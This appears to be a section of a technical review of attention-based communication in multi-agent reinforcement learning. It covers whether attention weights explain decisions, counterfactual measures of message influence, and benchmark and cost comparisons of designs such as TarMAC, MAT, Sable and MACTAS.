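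"Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that attention weights in text models did not reliably match each word's effect on the output, and that different weights often gave nearly the same output. The paper ranked words by how much the output changed when each one was left out, then compared that ranking with the attention weights. The average rank correlation ranged from 0.05 to 0.44 depending on the dataset, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The alternative weights could fall on entirely different words. For one negative film review, shifting the weight from "waste" to "was" left the model just as sure that the review was negative.

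Attention weights agreed more closely with a gradient-based measure of importance in simpler networks, where each word's vector depended on that word alone. The correlation was between 0.48 and 0.84 in these networks, compared with 0.08 to 0.47 in the recurrent networks. A likely reason is that a recurrent network mixes neighbouring words into each vector before the attention layer, so a weight on one word is partly a weight on its neighbours. A round of communication mixes agents' embeddings in the same way, which suggests that attention weights are more trustworthy in the first round than in later ones.

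Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019, *Attention is not not Explanation*) replied that Jain and Wallace's claim depends on how explanation is defined, and that a fair test has to involve the whole model. Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights while holding the rest of the network fixed, so Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained models from the start to produce misleading weights. Even where this worked, the misleading weights did poorly on a simple diagnostic test, and they concluded that the earlier results did not rule out attention as an explanation.

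Another of their tests replaces the learned weights with equal ones. If the model does just as well, the learned weights probably explain little about its decisions. Iqbal and Sha made the same comparison for MAAC, and the critic with equal weights matched the one with learned weights on two of their three tasks. The exception was Rover-Tower, so it is the only task with a good case for interpreting MAAC's weights.

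The debate over whether attention weights explain a model's decisions was still unresolved in 2024. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side. Naim and Asher, in *On explaining with attention matrices* (2024), argued that the formal case against attention as an explanation was mistaken, and that the effective part of the weights has a causal role in tasks that depend on context.

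### Testing the weights on teams

Kailas and colleagues brought the question to multi-agent reinforcement learning. They trained teams of three, four and five agents with MAPPO. Each policy had a single graph-attention layer that linked every agent to every other and to itself. They removed most of what agents could sense about each other, so that the team had to communicate:

- In Blind Navigation, each agent has to reach its own goal without collisions, and observes only its own position, velocity and goal.
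- In Blind Passage, the team has to get through a narrow gap in a wall and return to its formation on the other side.
- In Blind Discovery, at least two agents have to meet at a landmark, and each can sense only whether the landmark is within range.

They then applied three methods that explain a graph network by giving each link a strength. GraphMask keeps or drops each link and looks for the smallest set of links that leaves the output nearly unchanged. GNNExplainer searches for strengths between 0 and 1 that preserve as much information about the output as possible. AttentionExplainer uses the attention weights directly as the strengths.

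To score an explanation, Kailas and colleagues ran the policy again with altered links. Let F(G) be the output with all links intact, F(G_S) the output with each link scaled by its strength in the explanation, and F(G∖G_S) the output with each link scaled by one minus that strength. Then

positive fidelity = | F(G) − F(G∖G_S) |

negative fidelity = | F(G) − F(G_S) |

Positive fidelity is high if removing the explanation's links changes the output a lot, so those links were necessary. Negative fidelity is low if those links alone nearly reproduce the output, so they were sufficient. Delta fidelity is the first minus the second, and higher is better. The last measure is

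unfaithfulness = 1 − exp( −KL( F(G) ‖ F(G_S) ) )

where the KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Identical outputs give 0, and a divergence of 2 gives 0.86.

With ordinary training, the raw attention weights were informative, but GNNExplainer, which treats the policy as a black box, had higher delta fidelity. GraphMask came third. On unfaithfulness, the attention weights were slightly better than GNNExplainer in five of the nine combinations of task and team size and worse in the other four.

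Kailas and colleagues then retrained the policies with a penalty on spread-out attention:

L = L_PPO + λ H(α), where H(α) = −Σ_j α_j log α_j

The entropy H is 0 when all the weight is on one agent and 1.39 when four agents share it equally. The value of λ was 10 for navigation and 50 for the other two tasks. The attention weights became the best of the three explanations on both delta fidelity and unfaithfulness. GNNExplainer's results were mixed, and GraphMask became more faithful but did not improve on delta fidelity.

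The penalty reduced success only slightly in most settings. Success is the percentage of agents that reached their goals, except in Blind Discovery, where it is the percentage of episodes in which the team found the landmark.

| Task | Agents | Reward, no penalty | Reward, penalty | Success, no penalty | Success, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 3 | 2.32 | 2.29 | 99 | 99 |
| Navigation | 4 | 3.05 | 3.03 | 96 | 94 |
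| Navigation | 5 | 4.75 | 4.64 | 80 | 90 |
| Passage | 3 | 54.5 | 55.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Passage | 4 | 44.5 | 32.1 | 69 | 100 |
| Passage | 5 | 37.9 | 33.2 | 91 | 99 |
| Discovery | 3 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 92 | 87 |
| Discovery | 4 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 99 | 95 |
| Discovery | 5 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 92 | 95 |

The exception is the four-agent passage, where more agents reached their goals, but the reward fell by 28% and the share of episodes without a collision between agents dropped from 58% to 32%. In Discovery, the penalised team of four also needed 135 steps on average instead of 95, though the number varied by more than 100 steps between episodes. The paper gives results for 50 episodes per setting but not how much they varied between training runs, so small differences are weak evidence.

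Kailas and colleagues also tested the navigation policies on teams with one to three more agents than in training. The attention weights' advantage over GNNExplainer shrank as team size increased, until neither was consistently better.

### What the entropy penalty changes

The penalty changes the policy that the weights are supposed to explain. Part of the gain in fidelity also comes from how the scores work. Suppose four senders each send the number 1, the output is the weighted sum, and an explanation scales each sender's contribution.

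| | Equal weights | All weight on one sender |
|---|---|---|
| Full output | 1 | 1 |
| Output with the explanation's links | 0.25 | 1 |
| Output with the remaining links | 0.75 | 0 |
| Delta fidelity | −0.5 | 1 |

The two policies receive the same information and give the same output, yet the score rises from −0.5 to 1. The second score is accurate, because the second policy does depend on a single sender. The score rises because the second policy is easier to explain, which doesn't make the first policy's weights any more informative.

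The paper's theoretical argument is also weaker than it looks. It measures the distance between an explanation and its complement as Σ|2α − 1|, and shows that this is smallest when the weights are equal. But the distance doesn't grow at all until some weight passes one half. Changing a receiver's weights from (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) to (½, ½, 0, 0) halves the entropy and leaves the distance where it was. (Kailas and colleagues do note that the distance is flat near equal weights, which is why they penalise entropy instead.)

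The result still supports penalising entropy during training and deploying that policy if people will have to read the weights later. It does not justify reading influence from the weights of a TarMAC or MAAC network trained without the penalty. Kailas and colleagues' policies also had only one attention layer, so no information could pass through a third agent within a step, which makes the weights easier to interpret.

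### Changing a message and measuring the action

A more direct test of influence is to change one agent's message, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the receiver's action probabilities change. In the three-car example, VAIN's softmax weights are 0.881 for car 2 and 0.119 for car 3. Suppose car 1 brakes with probability 1/(1 + exp(−10(x − 0.5))), where x is the number it receives.

| Scene | Change | Probability of braking before | After |
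|---|---|---|---|
| A | Car 2 sends 0 instead of 1 | 0.978 | 0.007 |
| A | Car 3 sends 1 instead of 0 | 0.978 | 0.993 |
| B | Car 2 sends 1 instead of 0 | 0.022 | 0.993 |
| B | Car 3 sends 0 instead of 1 | 0.022 | 0.007 |

The weights identify the correct car here because the messages are of similar size and no later layer discards them. Scene B also shows that the result of a replacement test depends on the value that replaces the message. Car 2 sends 0, which adds nothing to the sum, so a test that sets its message to zero would find no influence. But car 1 is driving on because that 0 means car 2 is waiting.

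In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) measure a sender's influence by comparing the receiver's action probabilities across every message the sender could have sent, with the receiver's observation held fixed. They call this measure the causal influence of communication, and they applied it to pairs of agents that exchanged messages and then played a one-step game with new random payoffs each round.

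In games where each agent had two actions, an agent's message carried 0.20 units of information about its own next action, compared with 0.001 for random messages. But changing the message had practically no effect on the other agent in 89% of these games, and in 99.9% of games with eight actions. When Lowe and colleagues trained agents that received random messages in place of the real ones, the agents' own messages still predicted their actions just as well, and the reward was about the same.

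The pattern arose because each agent computed its action and its message from the same hidden layer, so the two were correlated whether or not anyone used the message. With separate networks for actions and messages, the value fell from 0.20 to 0.03. The learned weights were also misleading, since the receivers' first-layer weights on the messages were about as large as their weights on the payoffs. These were not attention weights, but attention weights can mislead in the same way.

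Lowe and colleagues also warn against testing whether messages matter by switching off the channel after training. A network may fail on an input of zeros because training never included such an input, even if the messages carried nothing useful. The same caution applies to fidelity scores, which are computed by running a policy after cutting or weakening links that were always present in training.

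Other studies use similar measures. *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit* (2019) compares a receiver's next choice and message with what they would have been had the sender said something else, and counts an exchange as a dialogue only if each agent influenced the other at least once. *Scalable Communication for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Transformer-Based Email Mechanism* (2023) computes the KL divergence between a receiver's action probabilities with and without a message, and uses it in training to teach agents when to send a message.

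### Influence on the action and on the return

A message can change an action for the worse. Zuo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MUTE*, therefore measure the change in the team's value. They remove agent i's message, let the other agents choose again without it, and compute

ΔQ_i = Q_tot(a) − Q_tot(ã)

where a is the original joint action and ã is the new one, with the sender's own action unchanged. With the payoffs used earlier, a message that makes car 1 brake in scene A is worth −1 − (−10) = 9. A faulty message that makes it brake in scene B is worth −1 − 0 = −1, though it changed the action just as much.

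Removing one message at a time misses the influence of duplicate messages. If two cars report that the crossing car is entering, removing either report leaves car 1 braking, so each has a value of 0, but together they have a value of 9. Shapley values would give each report 4.5, but the number of combinations they average over doubles with each added agent. Zuo and colleagues keep the simpler measure and accept that it can miss interactions among messages. In their analysis, MUTE's training objective keeps one of two duplicates.

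MUTE uses the value of each message to prune a policy that was first trained with unrestricted messages. A small attention network learns to predict the values of all messages at once. Further training then shrinks the low-value messages while keeping each agent's action values close to the originals. On a hard StarCraft map, MUTE sent fewer than 5% of the messages and matched the win rate of a method that sent all of them.

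The best evidence that the values are meaningful is a control experiment. When Zuo and colleagues pruned the same number of messages at random on another map, the win rate was about 50%, compared with about 80% for pruning by value. They also dropped messages at random after training on the hard StarCraft map. The win rate of MASIA, which sends every message, fell sharply once more than 20–30% of messages were lost, while MUTE still won about 90% of battles with nearly 80% lost. That comparison is harder to interpret, because MASIA had trained with unrestricted communication and MUTE had learned to rely on few messages.

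*Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (2024) replaces an agent's actions with random ones at chosen steps and measures the change in the final reward. The change shows how much the team depends on that agent, but not which agents' decisions it affected or whether it did so through messages or actions.

Researchers now run such tests on teams of language models that exchange text. *Agents that Matter* (2026) compares ways of measuring each agent's importance. One shortcut is to ask a model how well the team would have done without a given agent. On a planning benchmark, these judgements generally overestimated how well teams did when researchers removed agents. The paper concludes that importance depends on the intervention that defines it. *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* (2026) measures how a single message affects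 the receiver's answer while keeping the task and earlier conversation fixed. It then replaces selected activations in the receiver to test whether they reproduce the effect, and checks whether the message corrected the receiver's answer or reinforced an error the agents shared.

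## Which designs do better when compared on equal terms, and what do they cost?

CommNet's success rate on the easy version of the traffic junction was 99.7% when Das and colleagues introduced TarMAC, 93.5% when Liu and colleagues introduced G2ANet, and 71.5% in a 2025 comparison, even though the cars in that comparison could see one cell around them and Liu and colleagues' cars saw nothing. This 28-point spread is larger than most of the gaps between designs. Comparisons are more useful when they train every design with the same code and the same amount of experience, and preferably when they come from people who proposed none of the designs.

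### Averaging and attention as the team grows

Vanneste and colleagues changed only how agents combine the messages they receive. In their counting game, each agent has one of two labels and reports how many others share it. They varied the team size and the size of the label pool, and trained each version five times. This table gives the reward per agent, out of 1.

| Agents | Labels in the pool | No communication | Average | Attention |
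|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.379 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.380 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.379 | 0.999 | 0.941 |
| 3 | 24 | 0.379 | 0.993 | 0.847 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.149 | 0.930 | 0.858 |
| 16 | 3 | 0.073 | 0.564 | 0.492 |
| 24 | 3 | 0.065 | 0.381 | 0.363 |

Averaging was never worse than attention. With 16 or 24 labels, it led by a little over two standard errors. With more agents, it led by at most about 1.2 standard errors, so the results don't show that averaging handles large teams better. Attention also learned more slowly. The paper lists one set of training settings for each team size, not one for each encoder, so attention might have done better with its own settings.

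Neither design was close to its limit with 24 agents, because these networks can represent a perfect solution. Let each message have a 1 in the position of the sender's label and 0 elsewhere, so that entry l of the average, c_l, is the share of the other agents with label l. If h_l is the same entry of the agent's own message, a hidden unit can compute

ReLU(c_l + h_l − 1)

This equals c_l for the agent's own label and 0 for every other label, and the output layer only has to convert that share into a count, so the fall to 0.38 is a training failure. The agents that couldn't communicate did badly for the same reason. If the two labels are equally likely, always guessing the most common count would earn 0.50 with three agents and 0.16 with 24, well above what these agents earned.

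### Five designs at the same junction

In their 2025 study of network topology, Zhang and colleagues trained five existing designs on the easy traffic junction, with up to five cars on a 7 × 7 grid and one round of messages. They then trained all five again with two extra penalties in the loss. The first penalises entropy in the values within each message, to encourage compact messages, and the second penalises the average cosine similarity between different agents' messages, to encourage agents to send different things. The table gives success rates in per cent.

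| | Ordinary loss | With both penalties |
|---|---|---|
| CommNet | 71.5 | 99.8 |
| TarMAC | 79.4 | 97.6 |
| IC3Net | 87.7 | 100.0 |
| G2ANet | 96.1 | 98.6 |
| MAGIC | 96.7 | 100.0 |

With the ordinary loss, the two designs that both select and weight messages did best, and IC3Net, which gates messages and averages them, did better than TarMAC, which uses attention. With the penalties, all five designs came within 2.4 points of one another, and CommNet passed TarMAC. CommNet's architecture was the same in both columns, so its weak first result came from training, not from a limit on what averaging can represent. The penalties didn't speed up every design, and TarMAC needed 1,500 epochs to converge instead of 480. The paper doesn't report how much results varied between runs, so the second column isn't a reliable basis for ranking the designs.

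Zhang and colleagues also proposed a topology in which messages travel along one-way links that never form a loop. Agents early in the order send their observations and actions, and later agents use them to choose their own actions, much as in MAT. The comparison used five agents on a 10 × 10 grid, who were identical predators in one task and had specialised roles in the other. The table gives the average number of steps to finish, with the number of messages per episode in brackets.

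| | Identical agents | Specialised agents |
|---|---|---|
| IC3Net | 25.6 (343) | 52.6 (842) |
| MAT without its decoder | 30.1 (602) | 73.6 (1,529) |
| MAGIC | 13.5 (331) | 38.8 (1,257) |
| HetNet, built for mixed teams | 14.3 (249) | 25.9 (435) |
| Learned one-way links | 16.3 (98) | 20.4 (138) |

With identical agents, MAGIC and HetNet finished sooner than the paper's topology, although the paper describes its topology as better overall than every baseline. The topology's clear advantage is that it sends fewer messages. Dividing the total by the number of steps gives six or seven messages per step, compared with 20 if all five agents reach one another. The order of the links hardly mattered for identical agents, but shuffling it made teams of specialised agents much slower, which suggests that the learned order reflected who depended on whom.

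### MACTAS on StarCraft

Wojtala and colleagues compared the MACTAS module with two other communicating designs, MASIA and MAIC, and with QMIX without communication. All four used QMIX's mixing network. MASIA uses attention to compress the agents' observations into one vector. In MAIC, each agent models its teammates and uses the model to influence their action values. These are the win rates, in per cent, on four SMACv2 maps over five runs.

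| Units per side | MACTAS module | MAIC | MASIA | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss, 5 against 5 | 61.1 | 49.8 | 42.1 | 47.1 |
| Protoss, 10 against 11 | 40.6 | 31.9 | 25.9 | 30.1 |
| Zerg, 5 against 5 | 49.1 | 42.0 | 35.0 | 33.9 |
| Zerg, 10 against 11 | 34.8 | 23.5 | 22.9 | 24.5 |

The module did best on all four, by 7 to 11 points over the next best design, with standard deviations of mostly 3 to 5 points. On a wider set of SMACv2 maps, MASIA did better than plain QMIX on some and worse on others.

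The module did not lead consistently on the original SMAC, where Wojtala and colleagues shortened the time limits to make the maps harder. It was far ahead on two of the hardest maps, with a win rate of 84.8% against MAIC's 54.6% on one of them. But MASIA won 95.4% of battles on the map where 27 marines fight 30, compared with 82.4% for the module, and both MASIA and MAIC beat the module on a map with mixed units. MASIA was also slightly ahead on the Hallway task.

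The SMAC comparison is less equal than the SMACv2 one because of tuning. On SMAC, Wojtala and colleagues chose their transformer's size according to each map's difficulty, while MAIC and MASIA used the settings from their original papers. On SMACv2, the transformer had one size throughout, and other sizes gave similar results, so tuning is a less likely explanation for its lead there.

QMIX's agents never receive the others' information, so the gain of 10 to 15 points over QMIX combines the benefits of communication and attention. The distilled policies, which act without communication, show how much of the gain depends on communicating. On the Zerg map with 10 against 11, they won 27.9% of games, keeping about a third of the gain over QMIX, and that remaining gain is small enough that it could be noise. The module also roughly doubled the training time on that map, from 6.5 to 12.9 hours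 per million steps.

### Transformers against plain MAPPO and QMIX

The most independent comparison comes from Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. They proposed none of the 11 algorithms they tested, and ran each one five times on tasks without opponents, using agents that could not communicate while acting. The transformer they tested was MAT-Dec, which is MAT without its decoder. Higher scores are always better, but scores on different tasks are not comparable.

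| Task | MAT-Dec | MAPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 3 agents, 8 × 8 grid | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Foraging, 8 agents, 25 × 25 grid | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Warehouse, 4 robots, tiny map | 27.9 | 17.1 | 0 |
| Warehouse, 4 robots, small map | 0 | 4.1 | 0.01 |
| Covering landmarks, 8 agents | −6,843 | −5,926 | −6,414 |
| Cooperative Pong, from images | 200 | 13 | 200 |
| Overcooked, cramped kitchen | 0 | 280 | 0 |

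No design does best on every task. MAPPO was never the best on image tasks but rarely failed completely, and Papadopoulos and colleagues count it among the four most consistent algorithms. MAT-Dec was excellent at Pong but scored zero in all three Overcooked kitchens. The researchers attribute such failures to tasks that need a lot of exploration and synchronised action. In foraging, for example, several agents often have to pick up the same item at the same moment. Outside the image tasks, MAT-Dec took about twice as long to train as MAPPO, but less time than QMIX.

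Papadopoulos and colleagues used the published or default settings for every algorithm because preliminary tests showed no significant gain from tuning. A design whose published settings happen to suit these tasks still has an advantage.

In *Sable*, Mahjoub, Abramowitz and colleagues (2025) instead gave every method 40 tuning trials on every task, followed by ten training runs. They proposed their own method, also called Sable, but had no stake in whether MAT beat MAPPO. In the 2024 version of the paper, *Performant, Memory Efficient and Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, MAT had a normalised score of 0.69 on the warehouse tasks and MAPPO had 0.51. On simulated robots with continuous actions, MAT scored 0.45, behind both MAPPO at 0.60 and independent PPO at 0.50. Wen and colleagues had reported that MAT beat MAPPO on most of their robot-control tasks.

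Both studies include the hard version of the tiny warehouse map with four robots, but the methods rank differently in each. In one study, the tuned MAPPO delivered 15.7 shelves and MAT delivered 14.2 (interval 7 to 21). In the untuned benchmark, MAPPO delivered 17.1 and MAT-Dec delivered 27.9 (interval 8 to 48). MAPPO's two figures are close, but the transformer results are too uncertain to give much support to either ranking.

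### What the scores and messages cost

With N agents, training must store or recompute an attention layer's N² scores to update the weights. The table assumes three layers with four heads each, a training batch of 1,000 steps and four bytes per score. For communication, it assumes one round of TarMAC messages of 48 numbers each.

| | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores per head and layer | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
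| Memory for the batch's scores | 4.8 MB | 480 MB | 48 GB |
| Messages, if each goes to one receiver | 90 | 9,900 | 999,000 |
| Messages, if everyone can hear a broadcast | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Numbers each agent receives | 432 | 4,752 | 47,952 |

None of this matters with ten agents, but with 1,000 the attention scores alone could fill most of a large graphics processor's memory. This is consistent with Mahjoub and colleagues' measurements, in which MAT used more than 80 GB of memory in tests of up to 1,024 agents. Computing the scores in pieces and discarding each piece after use saves memory but doesn't reduce the arithmetic.

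Much of the quadratic computation happens during training or in a central controller. An agent that computes its own weights needs only its own row of scores. With 1,000 agents and keys of 16 numbers, that takes 16,000 multiplications, which is trivial for a small processor. Communication is then the tighter limit. If 1,000 agents each broadcast 48 numbers of 32 bits ten times a second, a shared radio channel has to carry about 15 megabits per second without losing messages to interference. A central unit that runs the whole network needs one message from each agent and sends one back, which makes 2,000 messages for 1,000 agents.

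Choosing actions one agent at a time adds a delay. If one run of MAT's decoder took a millisecond, choosing a joint action for 1,000 agents would take a second.

Wojtala and colleagues randomly cut communication links between pairs of agents for several steps at a time, and their module still performed well with up to 60% of the links down.

### Leaving agents out

A neighbour mask excludes agents beyond a certain range from the softmax, as REFIL does with agents outside a subgroup. With ten neighbours each, 1,000 agents need 10,000 scores per head and layer instead of a million, and the scores for the batch above take 480 MB. Using the mask assumes that only nearby agents matter, which is reasonable for collisions but wrong for Rover-Tower. The reduction also depends on density, because a fixed radius contains twice as many cars when traffic doubles.

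Information from further away can still arrive through intermediate agents. Wittner describes a design that relays messages over two links, and notes that relaying can delay information that a fully connected team would get immediately. If each car can communicate with cars up to ten ahead, news of a crash 100 cars ahead takes ten rounds to arrive.

Another remedy keeps only the agents with the highest scores, wherever they are. The crossing car, with a score of 2 against 0 for each of 99 irrelevant cars, had a weight of 0.069. If the receiver keeps only the top five, the weight rises to 7.389/11.389 = 0.649. This method assumes that few agents matter and that the scores already rank them well. If the receiver wrongly leaves out an agent, that agent's weight provides no training signal, so the mistake can persist.

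Selecting messages by score only partly reduces communication, because the receiver needs every key before it can rank the senders. In a TarMAC team of 1,000, an agent selecting five messages would receive 999 keys of 16 numbers and five message vectors of 32 numbers. The total is 16,144 numbers, about a third of what it would receive without selection. Computing the scores remains quadratic in team size unless an approximate search replaces it.

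### Replacing the softmax with a running sum

Sable keeps every agent in but drops the softmax. Without it, the sum over senders can be rearranged:

Σ_j (q_i·k_j) v_j = q_i S, where S = Σ_j k_jᵀ v_j

Here the vectors are rows, so S is a table whose size depends only on the lengths of the key and message vectors. If each vector has 64 numbers, S has 4,096 entries whether there are ten agents or 1,000. The network builds S once, and each agent reads from it with its own query. This technique, called retention, comes from language models.

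In the three-car example, let the key be (1, 0) for a car on the crossing road and (0, 1) for a car elsewhere, and let each car send 1 if it is entering a junction. Then S is (1, 0) in scene A and (0, 1) in scene B. Car 1's query (1, 0) returns 1 in scene A and 0 in scene B, and 99 more irrelevant cars would not dilute this result because they would change only the second entry of S. However, two crossing cars would give 2, so the layer needs a later normalisation to keep its outputs in range. A table of this size can also distinguish only a limited number of kinds of agent.

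With one head and vectors of 64 numbers, retention takes less arithmetic than attention only in teams of more than 64 agents. In a team of N agents, attention needs about 128N multiplications per agent, half for the scores and half to scale the messages. Retention needs 8,192 per agent, half to add the agent to S and half to read from it.

Sable also uses the same table, S, to remember earlier steps. At each new step it multiplies S by a number κ between 0 and 1 and adds the new terms, and it resets S when the episode ends. With κ = 0.9, an observation from ten steps ago still has 35% of its original weight. All the agents in one step get the same κ, so none loses influence because of its place in the list. Sable then chooses the agents' actions in turn, as MAT does, adding each action to a second table. Each choice takes a fixed amount of computation, but 1,000 agents still need 1,000 choices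 in sequence. According to *Oryx* (2025), which adapts Sable to learning from recorded data, the computation needed to act grows linearly with the number of agents and doesn't grow with time.

Sable scored highest on 34 of 45 tasks. It processed up to 6.5 times as many steps per second as MAT in tests of up to 512 agents, and needed about as much memory as independent PPO. The comparison with MAT does not isolate a single difference, however, because MAT uses only the current observations, while Sable also uses memory of the episode. On the simulated robots, Sable scored 0.56, below the 0.82 scored by a multi-agent version of soft actor-critic.

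The tests with the largest teams are weaker evidence about performance because Mahjoub and colleagues did not tune the methods for them. For thousands of agents, they also recommend training on one time step at a time and splitting the agents into chunks. The encoder then can't pass information among all the agents in both directions, so this network is more limited than the one that won the 34 tasks.

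State-space layers can also replace attention. Like retention, they carry a fixed-size summary from one item to the next, and they learn how much of it to keep based on each item. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective State-Space Models* (2024) replaces MAT's attention with them and reports matching MAT's performance in several standard environments. Like retention, state-space layers rely on a fixed-size summary being enough, and because they read the agents one after another, the order of the list can affect the result.

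*Learning to attend and reorder* (Feng, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAMPO, which sorts the entries of each agent's observation by their attention scores. An ordinary network then receives the most relevant unit in the first position, whatever order the game lists the units in. The agent's internal state can change the matrices that compute the scores, so the same unit can rank differently as the agent's situation changes. A weakness of sorting is that a tiny change in two close scores can swap two units and abruptly change the network's input.

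Feng and colleagues report that SAMPO, with one set of hyperparameters, beat the leading baselines on SMAC battles of many sizes, up to hundreds of agents. Using a single set makes it less likely that they tuned SAMPO to each map. But Ellis and colleagues showed that SMAC rewards fixed plans, so winning at that scale doesn't establish that the agents picked out the right units.

### Few runs, small teams and easy observations

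Most of these studies trained each design five times, which can be too few runs to detect even large differences. If two designs' win rates each have a standard deviation of 10 points across runs, the true difference between them must be about 20 points for a standard significance test to detect it 80% of the time. With the ten runs per design that Mahjoub and colleagues used, it must be about 13 points. Many of the differences reported above are smaller.

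The teams are also small. The topology study used five agents, the SMACv2 maps in the table have five or ten, and the largest foraging task has eight. With ten agents, full attention takes almost no compute, and a score gap of about 4 is enough to prevent dilution. These tests therefore provide little evidence about the team sizes at which masks or retention are supposed to help. The counting game had up to 24 agents but never required an agent to ignore anyone.

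Several tasks barely require information from other agents. MAPPO did best at covering landmarks with eight agents even though its agents could not communicate. In many versions of that task, each agent already observes where the others are, so even a good attention layer can't help much. Communication did help in the MACTAS tests on SMACv2, but Wojtala and colleagues did not try their module with equal attention weights, which did as well as learned weights on two of Iqbal and Sha's three tasks.
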